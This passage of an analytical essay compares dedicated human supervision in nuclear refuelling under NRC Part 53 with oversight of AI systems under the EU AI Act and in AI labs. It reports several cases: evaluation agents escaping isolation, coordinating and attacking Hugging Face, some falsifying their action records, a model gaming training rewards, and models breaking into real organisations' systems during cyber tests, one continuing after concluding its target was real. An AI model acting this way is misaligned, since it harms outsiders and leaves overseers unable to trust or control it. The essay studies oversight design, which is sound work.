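US nuclear regulators have moved more cautiously. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an alternative to the older licensing rules. Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) that the agency had finished it more than a year before Congress's deadline.

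Part 53 divides plants by how much they depend on people in an accident. In a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*, the design must keep the public safe without any important human action. Its safety features must work through inherent characteristics, such as a core that loses power as it heats up, or have engineered protection against human failures. Every other plant is an *interaction-dependent-mitigation facility*, where operators may be needed to deal with an accident.

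A nuclear plant can't qualify as self-reliant through software alone. When a member of the public suggested adding digital software and controls to the list of qualifying features, the NRC (2026) refused in its published answers to comments because it wanted highly robust mechanisms. A reactor company gets the lighter rules on operators only if the plant would stay safe through its physical design, whereas a rocket launch company may hand a decision to software if it can show that the system is reliable enough.

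The rules for a self-reliant plant are much lighter. Its staff can work under a general licence, which the regulation itself grants to anyone who holds such a post and has completed the plant's approved training and examinations. The plant reports their names to the NRC once a year. According to the NRC, the plant may not need staff on site at all times.

Both classes must still have a dedicated supervisor for core alterations. At an interaction-dependent plant this is a senior operator, whose license may be limited to fuel handling, and at a self-reliant plant it is a generally licensed operator. In both cases, the eCFR text bars the supervisor from other duties, as the older rule did. Even a reactor that may run with nobody on site therefore needs a qualified person to supervise whenever someone moves fuel in its core during a shutdown.

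The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC why an ordinary operator couldn't oversee fuel handling at an interaction-dependent plant. The NRC replied that senior and generally licensed operators are expected to pass tests on fuel-handling facilities and procedures, while ordinary operators are not.

This explains who supervises, but not quite why a self-reliant plant needs a supervisor at all. A likely reason is that the plant's inherent safety depends on the core being loaded correctly. The safety analysis assumes certain fuel in certain places, and a loading error can make that assumption false before the reactor starts. The NRC was willing to drop named overseers elsewhere. When another commenter asked it to require one person to direct everything on a shift, the agency called the idea overly restrictive.

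Part 53 removes the watcher more openly in *load following*, where a plant changes its output automatically to match demand on the electricity grid. The plant must be able to refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation, and the text in the eCFR allows any one of an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings, an automated control system or a licensed operator to do this. The rule treats the person and the machine as substitutes here, probably because the job is narrow. A demand is either within the plant's limits or outside them, and after a refusal the reactor keeps running as before.

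### Refuelling while the reactor runs

This whole requirement does not apply to refuelling at power in plants built for it. The NRC does not explain the exception in its replies on who may supervise fuel handling, so the justification has to be inferred from how these reactors work.

One such design, the pebble-bed reactor, may hold some 200,000 balls of fuel, each about the size of a billiard ball. Machinery takes balls out at the bottom, measures how much of their fuel is spent, and sends them back to the top or into storage. Canada's CANDU reactors also refuel at power, with remotely operated machines that push short bundles of fuel into horizontal tubes.

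The argument for the exception is strong for pebble-bed reactors. A crew loading a shut-down core must not start a chain reaction, but a reactor refuelled at power is already critical, and its control and protection systems are working. Each ball holds only 1/200,000 of the fuel, so a single mistake hardly matters. The balls move inside sealed, highly radioactive equipment, which leaves no deck to watch from. And because they keep moving for months, the plant would have to staff a dedicated post round the clock.

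The exception still requires some human monitoring. Another paragraph of the same regulation in the eCFR covers equipment that isn't classed as a control but may affect reactivity. Staff may operate it only while a licensed person monitors the state of the plant. That person may have other duties, so the exception reduces the attention given to the work.

Small errors can still accumulate. If a thousand balls pass the measuring station each day and a faulty instrument sends the wrong ones back, after a month it will have misjudged 30,000, or 15% of the core, without any single event that would cause alarm. Refuelling can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with reactivity. A CANDU fuelling machine clamps onto a tube full of hot, pressurised coolant, and a mechanical mistake there can start a leak while the neutron readings stay normal.

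A dedicated supervisor would be little help with the faulty instrument, because each ball would look right. An independent check of the measurements would help far more. The leak is a better argument for a supervisor, because it happens at a particular point in a movement, when an attentive person might see that the machine was out of position.

The exception therefore seems right for pebble beds but too broad. It applies to any reactor that is at power and can refuel in that state, regardless of how much fuel moves at once or whether the machine stops itself when something is wrong. A future design that exchanged large pieces of its core at power would also qualify. The NRC could still impose conditions when it licenses such a plant, but the company would then be negotiating over a protection that other plants must provide by default.

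### Microreactors and existing plants

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a set of rules for microreactors, would go further in removing people. As the agency described it in May 2026, it would let applicants include remote or fully autonomous operation, and would adjust staffing and qualifications to "potential reduced operator roles". Where operator action isn't critical to safety, companies could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover matters such as alcohol and fatigue. Core alterations do not appear in the agency's list of main features.

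One item on that list, loading the fuel at a factory and delivering the reactor with its core in place, could matter more for fuel loading than a change in staffing would. In its 2024 draft of Part 53, the NRC asked makers of factory-fuelled reactors to describe the independent physical mechanisms that would prevent a chain reaction. This approach is a step up the hierarchy of controls because the site no longer has to load the fuel and a physical device holds the reactor in a safe state during transport. Factory workers still have to load the fuel, but they can do it in the same building every time, with purpose-built equipment and much more practice than a crew that refuels every eighteen months.

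Remote operation is possible without Part 57. A commenter on Part 53 asked for a way to run several distant plants from one control centre. The NRC answered that an operator may hold a licence for several comparable reactors belonging to the same company, which need not be on the same site. That answer doesn't establish how many reactors one person can look after when two of them need attention at once.

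Existing plants appear to keep the older fuel-loading rule, which is in section 50.54. In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes to large parts of the same set of regulations, but the summary and contents of its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* list no change to operator staffing. They mention section 50.54 only for conforming changes about quality assurance.

### What has to take the watcher's place

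A device that replaces a human watcher works best when an instrument can measure its trigger, engineers can test it, and it can reach a safe state by itself.

| Step | What replaces the watcher | Trigger | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track work | A closed line, or equipment that warns of trains | The gang's request to the signaller, or an approaching train | No trains, or workers clear of the track |
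| Rocket flight | A computer on board | A crossed limit, a failing safety system or lost data | Engines off or the rocket destroyed, away from people |
| Load following | Automatic protection or control, or an operator | A demand outside the plant's limits | Output that stays within the limits |
| Refuelling at power | The reactor's control and protection systems, with a licensed person monitoring | Readings outside their limits | A shut-down, cooled reactor |

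Rockets fit this description best, though only for people on the ground. A rocket with a crew aboard also needs a way to pull the capsule clear before the charges fire. Closing a railway line keeps danger away instead of detecting it, so reaction speed hardly matters. But the closure can't detect when it has lapsed, so a device such as a shunt is worth having even on a line that everyone believes is closed.

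The standard of proof also varied. Launch companies have to meet a numerical target. British regulators didn't need a new experiment to show that a closed line is safer than an open one with a lookout, because the industry's standard already ranked it higher. Network Rail had to work out how to close lines more often and still run trains. For refuelling at power, most of the evidence comes from the safety case for the whole plant, and the exception doesn't require a separate test of the refuelling machine.

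The consequences of a false alarm help determine how sensitive a replacement for the human watcher can be. Stopping a train unnecessarily loses a few minutes, and refusing a harmless demand on a reactor loses a little income. A flight safety system that fires in error destroys the rocket and everything on it. Its designers therefore have to guard against firing in error almost as carefully as against failing to fire, which is one reason its limits take so much work before each launch.

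Loading fuel into a shut-down reactor fits only part of the description. A load gauge can stop a hoist automatically if an assembly snags, and a camera with suitable software could compare serial numbers with the plan. But an assembly that is starting to swing, or a crew that has lost its place on the move sheet, is harder to detect by measurement. The safe state also depends on where the assembly is when trouble starts. Automatic devices could take over much of the supervisor's checking, but the plant would still need someone on the deck to decide where to put the assembly down.

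## Human supervision of AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes a human overseer for some AI systems, although nobody has to appoint one yet. Many of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. Article 14 covers what the companies that build these systems must enable an overseer to do. Article 26 covers the duties of the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers.

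### The overseer in the AI Act

Under Article 14, builders must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to override any output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

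The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the builder and the regulator without undue delay and suspend its use.

The builder's instructions should help the overseer decide when to intervene. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, how closely the overseer followed those instructions will matter if the system causes harm. The overseer could therefore take the blame for a system that someone else designed, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

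A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes the rule both an independent check and a hold point. The separation matters because the hospital double checks described earlier were hardly ever separate. But EU or national law can lift the requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where such matching is most tempting.

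None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

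The Act does not refer to nuclear practice, so the comparison below is an inference from the two sets of rules.

| Feature of a dedicated role | Loading reactor fuel in the US | High-risk systems under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A step with bounds | A core alteration | None: oversight lasts as long as the system is in use |
| One named person | One senior operator on the deck | One or more people, whom the deployer chooses |
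| Proven competence | Examination and licence | Competence and training, but no examination or licence |
| Presence and stop authority | Presence explicit, power to stop only implied | Ability to stop explicit, presence not required |
| No other duties | Explicit ban | No ban |

The Act is better than the nuclear rule in that it mentions stopping the system, but it is looser on the other points. It probably doesn't bar overseers from other duties because it sets no bounds on the activity they oversee. A bank may use credit software all day for years, so an overseer with no other duties would hold a permanent post.

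The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires could reasonably include enough time to do the job, in which case a deployer who gives one clerk 500 automated decisions to oversee in a morning has broken the law. But the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and an inspector would have to show that 500 was too many. An interference ban presents a similar difficulty.

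### How often people catch the mistake

The Act's approach depends on a competent person noticing when to press the stop button. Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight such policies expect. He also thought the policies do harm, because a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works.

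Evidence of that kind has become easier to collect because AI agents often ask people for permission. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed the requests altogether or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

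To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second AI system that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%).

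Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped, from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human tester to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to those of the automated check, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. They caught six, so the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands. This counts against the common idea that a human reviewer will catch whatever the software misses.

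Testers also did worse as the session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. The direction of this change matches older research on vigilance and rare targets, although these testers were watching for dangerous commands as part of another job.

The testers' other job limits what the experiment can prove about dedicated oversight. They were there to write code, and each request interrupted them. A no-other-duties rule would forbid that arrangement, as it would have forbidden the arithmetic that Skitka's co-pilots had to do. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic ran the comparison before making its own automated check the default. It published no figures on how many harmless commands the testers and the automated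 check would each have blocked, so the comparison doesn't show whether either caught more dangers simply by blocking more commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the kind of work they were doing, and another AI model graded the harm.

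Anthropic mentions that users reject 39% of the whole-job plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference may be the most useful figure for designing oversight. Some of the rejected plans must be a matter of taste rather than danger, but people evidently read a plan, which comes once and covers the whole job, and stop reading requests to run commands after they have seen many of them.

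### Watching agents as they work

Human oversight of AI can involve two different jobs. A person can watch agents continuously while they act, or supervise a particular step that people decide to start, such as a large training run, a test that needs internet access or the release of a model.

An evaluation that the AI company OpenAI ran in July 2026 illustrates the scale of the first job. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

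Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents sent a message about every six seconds. Someone who needed 20 seconds to read each one would have taken almost 390 hours to read what the agents produced in about 125. The messages were the smaller part of the record, since each agent also left a very long transcript of its reasoning and actions. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 of these transcripts, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

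A person supervising AI agents couldn't fully trust their transcripts either. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. A refuelling supervisor doesn't have to consider this possibility when reading a crane's load gauge.

One person can't read along, and since one operator can handle only around ten robots, supervising 1,200 agents individually is not feasible. But a person could still have intervened. The agents exchanged their first messages on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. The first message was sufficient reason to stop, because isolated agents shouldn't be able to send any. Somebody who learned of it that evening would have had more than two days to understand the problem and end the runs. The time condition failed because noticing the problem took too long.

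An automatic alarm can supply that term when the sign of danger is obvious, such as a message that shouldn't exist. Subtler signs are harder to detect. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check with synthetic attacks designed to get past it, and Anthropic reports that the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Because the attacks were deliberately more adversarial than ordinary use, these figures don't measure the miss rate in normal work, but they do show that the check isn't complete protection.

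Claude Code also keeps a person involved. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to asking the user for approval. As in the arrangement Bainbridge described, the user takes over when the situation has become unusual, after a long stretch without needing to follow what the agent was doing. The handover would be better if it began with a summary of the blocked actions and a new plan to approve, since people seem to read plans much more closely.

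### Steps that people start

The second job looks more like loading fuel. Someone has to decide on a specific date to start a training run, and an error can be expensive or impossible to undo. The two steps differ, though, in how long they last and whether they have a safe stopping point.

| Step | How long it lasts | Safe stopping place | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The launch takes hours, the run weeks or months | The last saved copy of the model | A hold point before launch, then automated monitoring |
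| Giving a model internet access for a test | Hours or days | Connection cut, all runs ended | A dedicated supervisor with automated alarms |
| Releasing a model on the company's own servers | Often days or weeks, in stages | Access withdrawn | A hold point before each stage |
| Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Minutes | None once others have copies | A hold point, with an independent check |

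The last column is a judgement based on the earlier cases, and others might fill it in differently. Most of the steps seem to call for a hold point, because software has a natural pause before launch.

Supervising only the launch of a training run isn't enough, because problems can develop later. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in training had begun to game its tasks, collecting rewards without doing the work as intended. The company went back to a copy saved before the model had learned this and discarded three days of training. Like a slot in the fuel rack, the saved copy gave the crew a safe place to return to.

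A test in which an AI model has internet access is the best candidate for dedicated supervision, because the test has a beginning and an end, the model chooses its own actions during it, and the people it might harm are outsiders who don't know the test is happening. Anthropic's disclosures of July 2026 concern tests in which the model had internet access by mistake.

### The misconfigured evaluations

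To test whether a model could help attackers, companies give it a mock target to break into. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models in such tests had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have access, and neither company knew.

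A supervisor with a badly designed checklist would have missed this. If one line read "No internet access", the supervisor could have ticked it after reading the description of the test. That description wrongly said the test had no internet access, and everyone the supervisor might have asked believed it. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the plant's operators in the same way.

The supervisor would have needed to see the state of the connection itself:

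1. From inside the test environment, somebody tries to reach an outside address while the supervisor watches. The attempt has to fail.
2. The supervisor compares the network's own traffic log with the list of permitted connections.
3. Somebody checks every invented company name against real ones. In one of the incidents, the mock target shared its name with a real website.
4. The supervisor orders a practice stop and confirms that every run ends.

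The first item alone would probably have exposed the error in a few minutes, and it doesn't require deep knowledge of AI. Anthropic itself says that carefully checking internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have helped.

The joint declaration that both sides sign before an oil transfer fits the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular even better. Anthropic controlled the model and its instructions, and Irregular controlled the environment. If two named people had been required to agree in writing on what the model could reach, they would at least have had to discuss it. They might still have signed a false statement in good faith, so the practical test has to come first.

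Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. Watching the runs live would have been a much worse way to find the error, because nobody stays alert for something that rare. The open connection was far more common than its misuse, since it was present in every run of an affected environment whether or not the model exploited it. A supervisor should therefore check for the unsafe condition before a run starts and leave the search for misuse to machines.

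The models' reasoning contained some warning signs during the runs. In the four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued. In another incident, a newer model considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. The newest model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. An alarm triggered by such passages could have alerted a supervisor, though by then the model had usually done some harm.

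Searching afterwards was slow and incomplete. The first search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was not found until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for review by an AI model, which found nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 85 working years. All four incidents occurred in environments from the same partner, so one effective connection test there in January might have prevented all of them.

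Two other incidents from the same summer show the limits of checking a test environment before the test starts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection test would have found nothing unexpected. The supervisor would have needed a clear list of what the model was allowed to interact with and an alarm for anything else. In the OpenAI case, the agents got past the isolation through a flaw nobody knew about, so the environment would have passed inspection on the morning of the test.

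Anthropic's changes in August follow much the same reasoning. Before every evaluation, the company now asks outside testers to verify isolation, phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, and confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. In Anthropic's internal tests, an automated monitor blocks an attempt to leave the environment, ends the task and then alerts a person, who finds out why it happened. This is the reverse of the order on a refuelling deck.

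One of Anthropic's new practices comes close to a dedicated oversight role. Before an evaluation, testers should have the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment "under close human supervision". The step is bounded and dangerous enough to justify a person's full attention. But the guidance doesn't call for a named supervisor, describe the supervisor's qualifications or rule out other work, so a tester could comply by checking the screen occasionally while doing something else.

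Close supervision also depends on how the person responds to warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its people could judge them. It later froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks in use. The reviewers needed a limit on the number of warnings each person had to judge, much as a shipyard fire watch may cover only what is in clear view. A ban on other duties wouldn't have helped, because the reviewing itself overloaded them.

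### Licensing people or licensing firms

The proposals that have attracted the most attention would license organisations or give powers to the state. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law requiring a risk assessment before each new training run, and testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A licensed firm could send a different person every week, and none of them would hold an individual licence that could be revoked.

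After California asked for ideas in September, Anthropic and OpenAI gave different answers on who should be able to stop a dangerous AI system. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic would let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises.

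A court order is useful against a company that won't stop, but it is too slow to work like stop authority on a refuelling deck, where the decision takes seconds. OpenAI's approach is closer to the refuelling model. The company points out that no universal off switch exists, and that stopping might mean halting a training run, isolating an agent, withdrawing its tools or network access, or suspending a service. Somebody has to know in advance which of these applies, just as a refuelling supervisor has to know where the fuel assembly can go. OpenAI would divide the duties among developers, computing providers and deployers according to what each controls. That is sensible for companies, but it doesn't settle which person gives the order, especially outside working hours.

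The first objection to licensing individual overseers is that nobody has agreed what to examine. The physics of a reactor core is settled enough for a written exam, but the signs of danger in an AI system are partly unknown and change with each generation of models. A licence based on last year's signs could certify people to look for the wrong ones.

This argument is strong against a general licence for "AI safety" but weaker against a qualification for a single step. It is easy to test whether a person can tell an isolated test environment from a leaky one. An examiner can prepare twenty environments, leave five of them leaky and count how many of the five the candidate finds. Errors are much easier to plant in software than on a refuelling deck, and Anthropic planted them in its study with 1,053 testers. An employer could plant a fault every few weeks, tell the supervisor afterwards and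 record the results, which would supply the evidence that Green wanted.

Cost is a smaller problem for bounded steps than for continuous watching. Suppose a company opens or changes a risky test environment 20 times a week and a supervisor spends three hours on each. Two people could cover the resulting 3,120 hours a year. The delay may be a bigger problem than the wages, since a test that could have started at midnight has to wait for someone to arrive. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause, which covered the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, put it at a competitive disadvantage. A supervisor who stops work will hear the same complaint on a smaller scale.

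Among people who inspect systems for a living, the objection with the most support is that oversight can give false reassurance. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, and warned that outsiders would mistake a sample for an assurance. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access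 to assess AI risks*.

Krell's objection applies to anyone with a broad remit and little time, but less to a supervisor responsible for one test on one afternoon. A narrow role can still mislead people if a company advertises its supervised tests and lets the public assume that someone is also watching the AI agents its staff use every day.

### What developers adopted in late 2026

Since October, developers have moved from human approval of routine actions towards more deliberate pauses before large steps. On 22 October Anthropic said its automated check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on three subscription plans. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

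Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if security hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, Business Standard reports.

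The January condition is effectively a hold point that requires Anthropic's consent. The 14-day wait is weaker because it ends whether or not anyone has examined the model. An employer could strengthen it by naming someone to examine the model during those two weeks and extending the wait until that person signs.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The White House announced deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the announcement. The companies are to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical monitoring of their models by the end of December, and to have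 minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The quoted passages do not specify what the standards must contain, and they leave each company to decide whether a particular person must be present when a risky test begins.
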